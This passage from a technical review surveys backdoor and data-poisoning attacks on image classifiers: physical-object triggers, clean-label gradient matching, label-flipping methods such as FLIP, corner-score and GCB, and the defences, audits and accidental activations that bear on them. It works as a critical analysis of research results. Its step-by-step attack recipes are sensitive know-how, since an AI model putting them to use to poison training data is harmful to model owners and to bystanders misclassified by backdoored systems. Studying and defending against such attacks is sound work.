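For the main test on Open Images, Wenger and colleagues used the three triggers with the highest betweenness and retrained the last layers of a ResNet50 network. They repeated the test without the independent-set step, choosing classes that appeared with the trigger whether or not they also appeared with each other. They call the attack success rate "trigger accuracy".

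| Open Images | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Backdoor, full method | 72% | 68% |
| Backdoor, no independent-set step | 58% | 63% |

The backdoor worked on about two thirds of the pictures with the trigger. It also lowered clean accuracy by seven percentage points. Wenger and colleagues call this a small decrease, but a customer who expected 79% accuracy would probably notice it. The model with no backdoor chose the target class 0% of the time, which is a little surprising, since a ten-class model that misclassifies a fifth of ordinary pictures should choose any given wrong class about 2% of the time.

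Skipping the independent-set step lowered clean accuracy by another 14 points, which is good evidence that overlapping classes make the model less accurate. The evidence that the step also strengthens the backdoor is weak. The difference between 68% and 63% is smaller than the variation in the 63% figure (±8 points), and on ImageNet the attack succeeded less often with the step (58%) than without it (71%). Clean accuracy on ImageNet followed the same pattern as on Open Images, at 81% with no backdoor, 70% with the full method and 59% without the step.

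Results also depended on the network. With jeans as the trigger in Open Images, ResNet had the highest clean accuracy (77%) and attack success rate (75%). For Inception, the figures were 70% and 61%.

The attack worked better on a purpose-made set of photographs. The face study included a small object-recognition experiment with nine classes of simple household objects and a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger. At the same poison rate, the attack succeeded 84% of the time, with 89% clean accuracy. The sticker looked much the same in every picture, whereas jeans vary in colour and cut, and a picture may show only part of a leg.

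### A fifth of the training set

In these experiments, 20% of the training set was poisoned. With 250 clean pictures in each of ten classes, that means 625 poisoned pictures out of 3,125. All 625 carry the target label, so they outnumber the 250 genuine pictures in that class by five to two. If the target label is "guitar", most of the pictures in the guitar folder will show things like motorcycles, horses, umbrellas and shoes, and anyone who checks the dataset will notice.

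625 pictures would be a poison rate of only 0.04% in the whole of Open Images. But a model trained on the whole collection would also be trained on many correctly labeled pictures containing jeans, which would counteract the false labels, as the silver cars did in the earlier example. The ten-class datasets leave those pictures out. They also use classes that rarely appear together, which makes the trigger easier to learn than it would be in a collection not arranged for the purpose.

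Wenger and colleagues made their test more realistic by adding unpoisoned classes to the jeans dataset. With five extra classes from Open Images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time and clean accuracy was 71%. With ten, the attack succeeded 63% of the time and clean accuracy was 69%. The decline is small, but they first removed any picture from the new classes that also showed an object from a poisoned class, and 20 classes are still far fewer than the 483 in Open Images.

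These limits matter less for the purpose Wenger and colleagues had in mind. They wanted to give other researchers backdoored models with real objects as triggers, so that they could test defences without months of photography. Such a test only needs a model with a working backdoor, and how an attacker might have planted it matters less. The four defences from the face study also did poorly on these models. Abbasi and colleagues note that such datasets can help attackers as well as expose the threat.

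The method doesn't alter any images, so a dishonest annotator could in principle use it, although other researchers have designed attacks specifically for annotators. The method's main weakness is the large number of obviously false labels.

### Keeping the labels correct

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) shows how to plant a backdoor for a physical object without changing any labels or including the object in the poisoned pictures. In one example, the attacker slightly alters some correctly labelled pictures of koalas, and a model trained on them then classifies a cat as a koala when there is a tennis ball in the picture.

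An attacker could more simply add correctly labelled pictures of the target with the object, such as photographs of a company's chief executive in sunglasses. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tried this with five pairs of people in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, an earlier version of the work. For four pairs, the attack never made the model mistake one person for the other. For the fifth, it succeeded 81.5% of the time, probably because the target's own glasses resembled the sunglasses. It probably failed for the other pairs because correct labels do little to make a model learn the trigger, a problem Refool also faced.

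The 2026 attack instead alters the pictures so that they affect training in the same way as falsely labelled ones. It borrows from dataset distillation, a technique for compressing a large training set into a few examples that produce a similar model. The most successful of its three variants, gradient matching, works on the gradient, the list of numbers from which the training program calculates how to change each weight. The attacker computes two gradients:

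- g₁ comes from photographs of cats with a tennis ball, falsely labelled "koala". These pictures never enter the training set.
- g₂ comes from the altered koala pictures, with their correct label.

The attacker then adjusts the pixels of the koala pictures to minimise

1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

This expression is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Suppose a network has only two weights and g₁ is (3, 4). If the koala pictures' gradient, g₂, starts as (4, −3), the expression equals 1, and training on them does not help create the backdoor. If the attacker can change the pixels until g₂ is (4, 3), the expression falls to 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Training on the koalas then changes the weights in almost the same way as training on the falsely labelled cats.

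The other two variants are parameter matching, which compares the weights after some steps of training, and feature matching, which compares the average internal representations of the two sets of pictures. In the main experiments, no pixel could change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

When Dao and colleagues amplified the changes to the pictures, they saw the outline of sunglasses in some and several tennis balls in a koala picture. The changes also contain features of the source class (the cats, or the person who will wear the sunglasses). In the 2024 version, they removed every picture of the source person from the training set and relabelled the altered pictures of the target as that person. A model trained on this set recognised 75% of the source person's real photographs, but did not mistake any of 200 celebrities for that person.

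### Results with very few altered pictures

Dao and colleagues built two datasets. For faces, they photographed ten volunteers with seven objects and added pictures of 90 public figures. For animals, they added cats to a public collection of 45 other mammals and took 1,406 photographs of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. They altered 26 to 30 pictures, which made up 10% of the target class and 0.23% to 0.29% of the whole training set. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

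The table compares gradient matching with the ordinary method of adding falsely labelled photographs of the real object. "Last layer" means the victim retrains only the final layer of an existing network, and "whole network" means the victim retrains all of it.

| Trigger | False labels, last layer | Gradient matching, last layer | False labels, whole network | Gradient matching, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
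| Sunglasses | 99.3% | 95.2% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 89.9% | 95.1% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 77.9% | 87.1% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

Gradient matching did slightly worse than false labels on faces and better on animals. Dao and colleagues argue that a few falsely labelled photographs cannot cover all the sizes and positions a ball might appear in, whereas their altered pictures carry more general features of the object. The results for the tennis ball with the whole network are too close to support a firm conclusion, because both figures varied by about four or five points between runs. The other two variants, feature matching and parameter matching, were much less reliable in that setting, succeeding 32.2% and 2.2% of the time with the phone as the trigger.

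The success rates may also be too high, because the test used every photograph with the trigger, including the half that the attacker had used to prepare the altered pictures. If the attack worked on all of that half, an overall rate of 61.5% would mean only 23% on the rest. The true rate is probably between these two figures, but testing only on unused photographs would have been better.

Each trigger in the main table also has just one source and one target. In the 2024 version, gradient matching was tested with a tennis ball as the trigger and five other animals as targets, again altering 10% of the target class. It succeeded between 10% and 36% of the time with the largest changes allowed. Improvements to the method explain part of the difference. On the same pair of classes, the newer form of gradient matching succeeded 74.2% of the time and an older form, Sleeper Agent, 62.9%. The rest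 could come from other changes in the set-up or from the choice of koalas as the target.

Dao and colleagues also tested falsely labelled pictures with the object pasted in by software. When the victim retrained the whole network, real sunglasses activated the resulting backdoor only 17.3% of the time, and a real phone 1.2%. In the face study, real sunglasses and bandanas worked about as well as pasted ones on models trained with pasted objects. The two results are compatible because the face study poisoned up to 40% of the training set and retrained only the last layers. Pasted objects may adequately replace real ones only when the attacker can add a great many.

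The clean-label attack is more demanding in other ways, because the attacker needs access to the training data, photographs of the source class with the object, and knowledge of the victim's network design. Pictures prepared with a ResNet18 network worked 81.5% of the time on another ResNet18 when the attacker altered 20% of the target class, but less than 1% of the time on three other designs. Preparing the pictures with all four designs together raised the rate to 87–94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth, DeiT-tiny. The test included only designs used to prepare the pictures, so it is unclear how well the pictures would work on other designs.

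## Poisoning the labels and leaving the images alone

An annotator can change labels but not pixels, so the backdoor must use features already in the images. Wenger and colleagues' relabelled motorcycles and umbrellas are a simple example, but their method mislabelled a fifth of the training set. Later methods change at most 5% of the labels.

### Sets of classes

A multi-label classifier gives a separate yes or no for each class, so the correct labels for a street photograph might be "person, car, traffic light". Chen and colleagues use such a set of classes as the trigger. A malicious annotator finds every training image that contains the whole set and removes, adds or replaces a label. Removing "traffic light" teaches the model to overlook traffic lights in such scenes, adding "truck" teaches it to report a truck that is not there, and replacing one label with another does both.

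COCO has 80 classes and therefore 2⁸⁰ possible sets. The attacker narrows them down in three steps:

1. Discard sets with more than a few classes.
2. Keep the sets that occur in a suitable share of the training pictures. The attacker cannot add pictures, so the choice of set also determines the poison rate.
3. From what remains, pick the set that would do the most harm, such as one that is typical of road junctions.

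When Chen and colleagues relabelled 280 COCO pictures (about 0.35% of the training set) using sets of two to six classes as triggers, the success rate fell as the sets grew. They attribute this to pictures that contain only part of the set. For example, a picture with a car and a traffic light but no person keeps its correct labels, which teaches the model to keep labelling traffic lights. Larger sets have more of these partial matches.

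In the main tests on the two VOC collections, which have 20 classes, the attacker removed the label "car" from pictures with a person and a car. These pictures made up 5% of the training set. In COCO, the attacker removed "traffic light" from pictures with a person, a car and a traffic light, which made up 1.5% of the training set.

| Collection and network | mAP, no backdoor | mAP, backdoor | Object missed, no backdoor | Attack success |
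|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, ML-Decoder | 95.2 | 93.7 | 9.4% | 88.1% |
| VOC 2007, ML-GCN | 90.8 | 89.9 | 23.6% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012, ML-Decoder | 95.0 | 93.5 | 10.4% | 85.5% |
| VOC 2012, ML-GCN | 90.1 | 89.2 | 27.8% | 85.0% |
| COCO, ML-Decoder | 90.0 | 89.5 | 9.6% | 89.1% |
| COCO, ML-GCN | 82.6 | 82.3 | 36.6% | 96.1% |

The fourth column shows that models without a backdoor often miss the object too, so Chen and colleagues calculated the success rate only over pictures that the unpoisoned model got right. Their headline figure of 98.2% is the highest rate reached during training. If the owner kept the most accurate version of the model, the rate would be the 96.1% in the table.

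The small losses in mAP can hide a large loss in a single class. With 20 classes, a 1.5-point drop in mAP could come from a 30-point drop in just one. Xu and colleagues found this kind of concentrated loss when they ran the attack themselves. On VOC 2007, the overall mAP was 91.8, but the attacked class scored only 74.8. A customer who checked each class separately would see the damage.

The backdoor was also fairly hard to remove. After Chen and colleagues retrained part of a poisoned COCO model on 5,000 correctly labelled pictures, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time. *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposes a defence against this attack, based on differences in how the network's weights converge during training.

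### Labels that imitate a stamped trigger

Most image classifiers give each picture a single label, so an annotator has no sets of labels to work with. In FLIP ("Flipping Labels to Inject Poison"), by Jha and colleagues, the attacker instead wants a conventional trigger, such as a pattern of faint stripes, to make the model classify a truck as a deer, even though no training picture has the stripes. The attacker looks for false labels that change the network's weights in the same way as pictures stamped with the trigger would. Gradient matching, which hid the influence of a tennis ball in pictures of koalas, uses the same idea but adjusts pixels instead of labels.

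FLIP has three steps:

1. **Train an expert.** The attacker adds stripes to copies of all 5,000 truck pictures in CIFAR-10, labels them "deer" and trains a backdoored model, saving its weights along the way. This model only helps to design the labels, and the victim never receives it.
2. **Match its training.** From a saved set of weights θₖ, the attacker takes one training step on a poisoned batch, which leads to θₖ₊₁. The attacker then returns to θₖ and takes a step on the same pictures without stripes, using adjustable labels, which leads to φₖ₊₁. The labels can be fractional at this stage, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. The attacker adjusts them to minimise ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².
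3. **Round the labels.** Each picture gets a score, which is the logit of its most likely wrong class minus the logit of its correct class. The attacker changes the labels of the highest scorers to that wrong class.

Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 0, and the expert's step takes them to (3, 4). If training on the unstamped pictures with their correct labels takes the weights to (3, 0), the expression in step 2 is 16/25 = 0.64. If adjusted labels take them to (3, 3) instead, the expression falls to 1/25 = 0.04, because the unstamped pictures now move the weights to almost the same place as the stamped ones.

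The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32 network. Without false labels, clean accuracy was between 92.4% and 92.6%.

| Trigger added to test pictures | Success, 300 false labels | 500 | 1,000 | Clean accuracy, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint stripes | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| Small patches in all four corners | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 90.8% |
| Three altered pixels | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 90.0% |

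A thousand labels is 2% of the training set. Relabelling random trucks took about ten times as many false labels, so the choice of pictures matters a great deal. Picking the pictures whose pixels most resembled the stripes did no better than picking at random. FLIP must therefore rely on some less obvious link between the chosen pictures and the trigger, which Jha and colleagues do not identify.

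The attack was weaker on some other networks and datasets. With 1,000 false labels and the striped trigger, it succeeded 48.0% of the time on a VGG-19 network, and its success rate levelled off at about 57% on Tiny-ImageNet. It also weakened when the attacker wanted the stripes to work on pictures of any class, or knew only part of the training data.

Evidence is mixed on whether the attacker must know the victim's network. When Jha and colleagues designed 1,500 labels with a ResNet-32, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on a ResNet-18. Oddly, labels designed for the ResNet-18 itself had a lower success rate, 82.4%. The rate was 40% when the victim retrained only the last layer of a large vision transformer. Xu and colleagues found that FLIP worked on networks similar to the attacker's but succeeded only 3.4% of the time on a vision transformer.

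A variant called softFLIP attacks knowledge distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the predictions of an existing "teacher". An ordinary backdoor does not carry over to the student. In one test, the trigger worked 99.9% of the time on the teacher but 0.2% of the time on the student, because the student was trained only on clean pictures, which the teacher labelled normally. softFLIP blends the fractional labels from step 2 with the correct ones, and training the student on these blended labels does pass on the backdoor. They work better than whole labels because the attacker does not have to round them.

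### A score from the corner of the picture

The stripes in FLIP do not occur in ordinary photographs. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* instead looks for a feature that some pictures already have. The feature should be present in the same share of training pictures as the attacker can relabel, simple enough for the network to learn before anything else, and possible to add to other pictures with a tiny edit.

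The attacker scores each picture from the 3 by 3 square of pixels in its bottom right corner, multiplying each pixel value by a fixed weight from a grid K and adding up the results over the three colour channels. The pictures with the highest 5% of scores count as having the chosen feature, and the attacker labels them all "frog". Because the attacker sets the threshold after ranking the pictures, the first condition holds exactly.

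If a picture's score is too low by an amount d, the smallest edit that makes up the difference in a single colour channel is

Δ = d × K / ‖K‖²

Suppose the square has only two pixels, with weights 3 and 4, so that ‖K‖ = 5. To raise the score by 5, the attacker adds 5 × 3/25 = 0.6 to one pixel and 5 × 4/25 = 0.8 to the other. The size of this edit is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, the limit used in the main experiments. A picture that needed a rise of 8 could not reach the threshold within the limit.

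| Dataset and network | Success, unedited pictures with the feature | Success, edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 61.1% | 76.6% |

The MNIST test used a 16 by 16 square because the corners of those pictures are mostly blank. On CIFAR-10, pictures that had the feature by chance triggered the backdoor more often than edited ones. The gap widened at a poison rate of 2%, when most edited pictures failed to trigger it but most unedited ones still did. This may be because a lower poison rate means a higher threshold, which fewer pictures can reach with a small edit. Optimising the grid K to make edits more effective raised the success rate for edited pictures but lowered it for unedited ones.

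According to the paper, more complicated data augmentation, in which the training program randomly alters pictures, could disrupt the attack. Random cropping would be a problem because it changes which pixels are in the corner.

### Why false labels cost accuracy

As with the silver cars, a model that learns the false rule also applies it to ordinary test pictures with the same feature. In the corner-score attack, about 4.5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures would have a high score but not show a frog. If the model labels 89.9% of them "frog", it loses roughly four percentage points of clean accuracy. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes the loss from raising the poison rate as slight, but a customer would probably notice a four-point drop.

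An attacker can reduce the loss of clean accuracy by relabelling fewer pictures, but the backdoor then becomes harder to learn. Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off on six datasets and report that with FLIP, clean accuracy often fell by an average of more than 8 percentage points once the attack's success rate passed 50%.

The 8% average loss is much larger than the loss of less than two points that Jha and colleagues found, partly because the tests differ. Xu and colleagues required the trigger to work on every class except the target, whereas Jha and colleagues mostly attacked only trucks. The average also includes datasets on which FLIP did badly, such as traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 alone, Xu and colleagues report a loss of about four points in their text, but their tables show a clean accuracy of 91.9% for FLIP and 93.9% for an unpoisoned model, a loss of two points.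 The 8% figure measures FLIP on a harder task across varied datasets and does not apply to every use of the method.

Even a small loss in overall accuracy can fall mostly on one class. When Xu and colleagues ran FLIP against a single class of CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points, but accuracy on that class fell by as much as 13.3 points. With 1,000 test images per class, that class accounted for 133 of about 170 additional errors.

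The July 2026 revision of the paper describes the link between poison rate and lost accuracy as an experimental observation and notes that the two need not be equal. The loss depends on the rule the model learns.

### Letting a generator find the feature

Xu and colleagues try to improve the trade-off by finding a feature that a network can learn from very few examples. They call their attack Generative Clean-Image Backdoors, or GCB, and set three requirements for the feature:

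- **Existence.** Some training pictures must already have it, since the attacker cannot add it to them.
- **Separability.** Pictures with and without it must be easy to tell apart, so that a few false labels are enough.
- **Irrelevancy.** It should have nothing to do with the ordinary task. If the feature helped to distinguish cats from dogs, a false rule about it would cause mistakes on both.

GCB finds such a feature with a modified generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator makes pictures and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. An InfoGAN gives the generator an extra input, the code c, and adds a recogniser trained to infer c from the finished picture. In GCB, c is either 0 or 1, and the generator alters a real picture x. The network is conditional, meaning all three parts also receive the picture's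 correct label y.

With G for the generator, D for the discriminator, Q for the recogniser and x̂ = G(x, c, y) for the rewritten picture, training solves

min over G and Q, max over D: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] − λ E[log Q(c | x̂, y)]

where E is an average over the data and λ sets the weight of the last term. The first two terms serve existence, because the generator does well only if its pictures resemble real ones. The last term serves separability, because it is small only when the recogniser can tell from the picture whether c was 0 or 1. The label y serves irrelevancy. The program draws c at random, independently of y, so a code of 1 has to look different from a code of 0 among cats and also among trucks, which encourages the generator to vary something other than the subject.

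On most datasets, the generator learned to use colour as the trigger, sometimes combined with position or contrast. It changed stroke thickness on handwritten digits and background colour on celebrity faces. The attacker has little control over which feature becomes the trigger. On one dataset, changing the learning rate changed the trigger from a colour to a frame around the picture.

The recogniser then scores each real training picture by Q(c = 1) − Q(c = 0), so a picture with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.90. The attacker ranks the pictures outside the target class by score and relabels the highest-scoring ones. CIFAR-10 has 45,000 such pictures outside the target class, so poisoning 0.5% of them means 225 false labels.

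With that many, Xu and colleagues report a 97.9% success rate and a loss of less than one point of clean accuracy, though another table in the paper gives 100% success at the same poison rate. With only 45 false labels, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was harder. The attack succeeded there 92.1% of the time at a poison rate of 0.5% and 45.9% at 0.1%. An annotator who saw only a tenth of CIFAR-10 could reach a 90.3% success rate, compared with 20.4% for FLIP.

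The loss of accuracy is small mainly because the poison rate is small. A model that applied the false rule perfectly to 0.5% of the test pictures outside the target class would lose only 0.45 percentage points. At a poison rate of 1%, the poisoned model's clean accuracy was 92.6%, 1.3 points below the 93.9% reported elsewhere in the paper for an unpoisoned model, although the two figures may come from slightly different set-ups. GCB therefore makes the trade-off much better for the attacker but does not remove it.

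Xu and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time:

| Part removed | Success on CIFAR-10, 1% poison rate | 0.1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.5% |
| Discriminator | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Recogniser's term (darkest pictures relabelled instead) | 42.9% | 2.9% |
| Correct label as an input | 98.9% | 85.3% |

The success rate understates the harm done by removing the label. Without the label, the generator tended to turn every picture into something resembling a single class, so the classifier was no longer misclassifying a recognisable cat or truck. To check for this, Xu and colleagues rewrote the whole dataset, kept the original labels and trained a new classifier on the result. It was 91.2% accurate with the full method and 14.3% without the label.

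Even the 91.2% does not prove that the rewritten pictures still show their original subjects. The generator receives the correct label, so it could encode that label in the pixels in a way that a network can detect but people can't see. Asking people to identify the subjects would be a more direct test.

### Which attacks work on unedited test pictures

The table gives one representative result for each method, with and without edits to the test pictures.

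| Method | Share of training set relabelled | Success on unedited test pictures | Success on edited test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of classes (COCO, ML-GCN) | 1.5% | 96.1% | Edit not needed |
| FLIP (CIFAR-10, stripes) | 2% | Not designed for this | 99.4% |
| Corner score (CIFAR-10, ResNet-20) | Up to 5% | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| GCB (CIFAR-10) | 0.45% | Not reported | 97.9% |

Of the four attacks, only Chen and colleagues' needs nothing more than the right objects in front of the camera. The corner score also works on unedited pictures, but only on the one in twenty with a high score, and nobody could arrange a real scene to produce one reliably.

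GCB is the easiest to misread because its trigger comes from real pictures, but the attacker still alters every test picture using the generator with c set to 1. The attacker also gives the generator a label for what the picture shows. Xu and colleagues always supplied the correct label and did not test the attack with a guessed one.

An unedited picture with a strong enough colour cast might also activate the backdoor, but there is no reported success rate for such pictures. The evidence suggests they would work less well than rewritten ones. Xu and colleagues describe GCB as asymmetric, because the rewritten test pictures show the feature more strongly than the relabelled training pictures do. During training, the success rate on rewritten pictures approached 100% within four passes through the data, while the model was slower to give the target label to the relabelled pictures.

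The same gap limits what their theory explains. They prove that the success rate is at least 1 − δ − ε, where δ is the share of real pictures with the feature that the model does not assign to the target class, and ε is the total variation distance between those pictures and the rewritten ones. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.10, the attack succeeds at least 85% of the time. But when the model still fails to assign many of the relabelled pictures to the target class, δ is large and the bound is weak, so the high success rate at that stage must come from the exaggerated feature in the rewritten pictures.

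GCB also succeeded less often than Chen and colleagues' method in a multi-label setting. At a poison rate of 5%, the success rates were 67.5% versus 87.5% on VOC 2007 and 70.1% versus 85.2% on VOC 2012. However, GCB barely affected accuracy on the class under attack.

### How GCB fared against defences

Xu and colleagues tested nine recent defences that do not require a separate set of trusted pictures on CIFAR-10. Six left the attack's success rate at 100%. They also tested seven defences that use trusted pictures, giving the defender 2,500 correctly labelled ones, or 5% of the dataset. They tested several defences on CIFAR-100 as well. The table includes every defence that brought the attack's success rate below 75%.

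| Defence | Dataset | Trusted pictures or outside model | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-10 | – | 92.6% | 100% |
| FT-SAM | CIFAR-10 | Trusted pictures | 92.7% | 1.8% |
| SAU | CIFAR-10 | Trusted pictures | 90.6% | 5.4% |
| PGBD | CIFAR-10 | Trusted pictures | 85.5% | 21.1% |
| MSPC | CIFAR-10 | Neither | 91.5% | 23.9% |
| ReBack | CIFAR-10 | Neither | 88.7% | 71.6% |
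| None | CIFAR-100 | – | 70.2% | 96.7% |
| DBD | CIFAR-100 | Neither | 62.1% | 1.3% |
| CLIP-guided defence | CIFAR-100 | Outside model | 68.6% | 0.0% |

According to the paper's main text, MSPC is the only effective defence among the nine. MSPC looks for training pictures whose predicted class stays the same when their pixel values are multiplied. The results in the supplement are less favourable to the attack, since FT-SAM removed the backdoor almost completely with no loss of clean accuracy. FT-SAM retrains the model on the trusted pictures with an optimiser that favours solutions in which small changes to the weights do little harm.

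Several of the successful defences rely on information that a dishonest annotator cannot corrupt. FT-SAM uses correct labels from elsewhere. DBD begins by training the network without any labels, though this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by eight points. The CLIP-guided defence uses a large model trained by someone else on different data. But outside information is not enough by itself. The other four defences with access to the same 2,500 pictures as FT-SAM left attack success rates between 78% and 100%.

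Older defences did poorly. Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion, gave poisoned and unpoisoned models similar scores, and pruning unusual neurons did not lower the success rate on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues attribute much of this resistance to the difference between the training and test triggers, since many defences rely on the two looking alike.

### What a label audit could catch

A person can see that a truck labelled "frog" is mislabelled, but first has to find the false labels among tens of thousands of correct ones. How hard that is depends on the attack.

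GCB puts 225 false labels in CIFAR-10. An auditor who checked 500 pictures at random would expect to find about two of them, which could pass for ordinary labelling mistakes. Checking 500 pictures with the target label would reveal about 22, but an auditor who doesn't know the target would have to check 500 pictures in each of the ten classes, a tenth of the whole set. The corner-score attack is much easier to catch. It adds about 2,250 false "frog" labels to 5,000 correct ones, so almost a third of the pictures labelled "frog" show something else. In a dataset with classes of equal size, counting the labels would reveal the excess.

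Counting how often labels appear together could also expose Chen and colleagues' attack. Their annotator removes a label from every picture that contains the whole set of trigger objects, so no picture in the poisoned VOC data is labeled with both a person and a car. Honest annotators often overlook objects, but that would hardly explain the complete absence of such a common pair.

None of the four papers reports a test in which people check the labels. The tests so far are automatic, with mixed results:

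- CleanLab, a program that uses a model's predictions to find likely labelling errors, did not isolate GCB's false labels. The model was as confident in many of them as in correct ones, probably because it had learned the false rule.
- Five training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels left GCB's success rate at 100% on CIFAR-10 and between 78% and 94% on CIFAR-100. These methods expect errors to be random, and GCB's errors follow a pattern. On CIFAR-10, four of the five cut a strengthened version of FLIP from 78% to between 9% and 36%.
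- SPECTRE, which looks for statistical outliers in a network's internal representations, removed all of FLIP's false labels in Jha and colleagues' tests. Two simpler filters of the same kind missed almost all of them. Xu and colleagues do not include SPECTRE among the defences they tried on GCB.

These experiments also leave out another common safeguard, which is having several people label each picture. Suppose three randomly chosen annotators label each picture, the majority decides, and one annotator in ten is a colluding attacker. The attackers would control the majority for about 2.8% of the pictures, or 1,400 in CIFAR-10. Those would include only about six of GCB's 225 preferred pictures, so the attackers would have to use weaker examples of the feature. GCB still worked when the attacker could choose from 10% of the training set, but Xu and colleagues did not test a share as small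 as 2.8%.

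## When the backdoor fires on ordinary images

Each accidental activation is a risk to the attacker, because even an owner who never checks the training labels may discover the backdoor through the mistakes it causes on harmless pictures.

A backdoor that fires by accident can also harm bystanders. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) made object detectors miss anyone wearing a certain blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. They bought the shirt online for about $3.50, and other people can buy it too. A car with this backdoor could fail to detect a stranger wearing one.

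### How many to expect

The expected number of false activations is

N × p × s

where N is the number of pictures the model sees, p is the share that contain the trigger, and s is the attack success rate. The share p should leave out pictures of the target class, for which the target label is correct.

The table applies this to three triggers. The success rates are close to those in the experiments. The share for green cars comes from CIFAR-10, and the other two shares are invented.

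| Trigger | Share of pictures | Success rate | False activations in 10,000 pictures | In 1,000,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two particular people together | 0.0001% | 86% | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Green car | 0.06% | 100% | 6 | 600 |
| Jeans | 5% | 75% | 375 | 37,500 |

Suppose the owner has 10,000 validation pictures and expects 92% accuracy, or 800 errors. The random choice of pictures changes the number of errors by about 27 in either direction (one standard deviation, √(10,000 × 0.92 × 0.08)), so the owner couldn't distinguish six extra errors from green cars from random variation. The jeans trigger would lower accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, which the owner would notice. But once the model is in use, even the rare green-car trigger would cause 600 errors a day in a system that processes a million pictures daily.

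Checking which wrong labels a model gives is a more sensitive test than counting its errors. If a normal ten-class model spread its 800 errors evenly, it would give each label wrongly about 80 times. The jeans backdoor would raise that number to about 455 for one label. Six green cars mislabeled as birds would hardly change the total for "bird", but they might stand out among the cars the model called birds, since a normal model seldom confuses the two.

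None of this works if the validation set lacks the trigger. Wenger and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on pictures without the trigger, so the 77% they report for the jeans backdoor excludes the errors the model would make on ordinary pictures of people in jeans.

The formula also covers only pictures that contain the real trigger. The model may also respond to similar objects, or it may have learned a much broader rule than the attacker intended. Each case adds a term, the share of pictures of that kind multiplied by the rate at which they set off the backdoor. Either term can be larger than the one for the real trigger.

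### The real trigger appears by chance

The risk of chance activation is why Wenger and colleagues discarded "human eye", "human hand", "man", "woman" and similar candidates from their search.

That decision was based on judgement rather than a measured rate, and it kept jeans, chairs and wheels, which are fairly common. The search method makes the problem worse because it favours common, well-connected objects, which are also the most likely to appear in a harmless picture. The model may also have learned to detect people instead of jeans, in which case people would be the trigger even though they had been excluded.

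An attacker can instead choose a rare feature as the trigger. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) searched clean driving data for patterns that resembled its triggers and found cone-like shapes in only 129 images and no mud-like textures. It then required each trigger to differ from such harmless patterns by more than 0.15 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. This search is a sensible precaution, but its result holds only for roads like those in the dataset, and a car driving past roadworks will encounter many more cones.

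Dao and colleagues instead describe a backdoor meant to work only when the attacker wears sunglasses. They argue that if sunglasses made the model identify everybody as the chief executive, innocent wearers would set off the backdoor and report the fault. However, they found that other people and other objects could still activate it, which they call a key limitation. They took 21,238 face pictures, including 8,104 to test for such accidental activations.

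### Something similar appears

The 2021 version of *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* measured false alarms from similar objects and reports the results in an appendix. The researchers photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and counted how often each one activated a backdoor trained on a bandana and another trained on a pair of sunglasses. They also tested the sunglasses backdoor with 15 other pairs.

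| Backdoor | 26 common accessories | 15 other pairs of sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Bandana | More than half of them activated it over 50% of the time | Not reported |
| Sunglasses | 20% on average | One pair activated it at least sometimes, the others never |
| Sunglasses, with no eyeglass wearers in the training set | Over 50% on average | All 15 activated it every time |

Headbands and hats were among the accessories that most often falsely activated the bandana backdoor. Such look-alikes can easily be more common than the trigger itself. Suppose that one person in 1,000 wears the trigger bandana and one in ten wears some other accessory that activates the backdoor half the time. Among 10,000 people, the bandana would cause about 10 false activations and the other accessories would cause 500.

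The last two rows show how much the backdoor's behavior depends on the rest of the training set. Three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses in their clean pictures. Those pictures were correctly labeled, so the model learned from them that glasses alone do not indicate the target person. When the researchers removed these three people, the backdoor responded to any sunglasses. This also cut the number of classes from ten to seven, but that is unlikely to explain a jump from almost no false activations to 100%.

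Oddly, the original sunglasses backdoor responded more to scarves and headbands than to other sunglasses. It may have partly learned to respond to anything unusual on a face, and the eyeglass wearers in the training pictures corrected this only for glasses. The false alarm rates may also be unusually high because a quarter of the training pictures had false labels. Training on a large collection with many correctly labelled hats and scarves would probably produce a narrower rule.

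A backdoor can also be too narrow, as Li and colleagues found with fixed patterns. Photographs of a real object vary in angle, size and lighting. This variation makes the backdoor more reliable for the attacker, but it also makes the model less likely to learn to ignore similar objects.

### The model learns a broader rule

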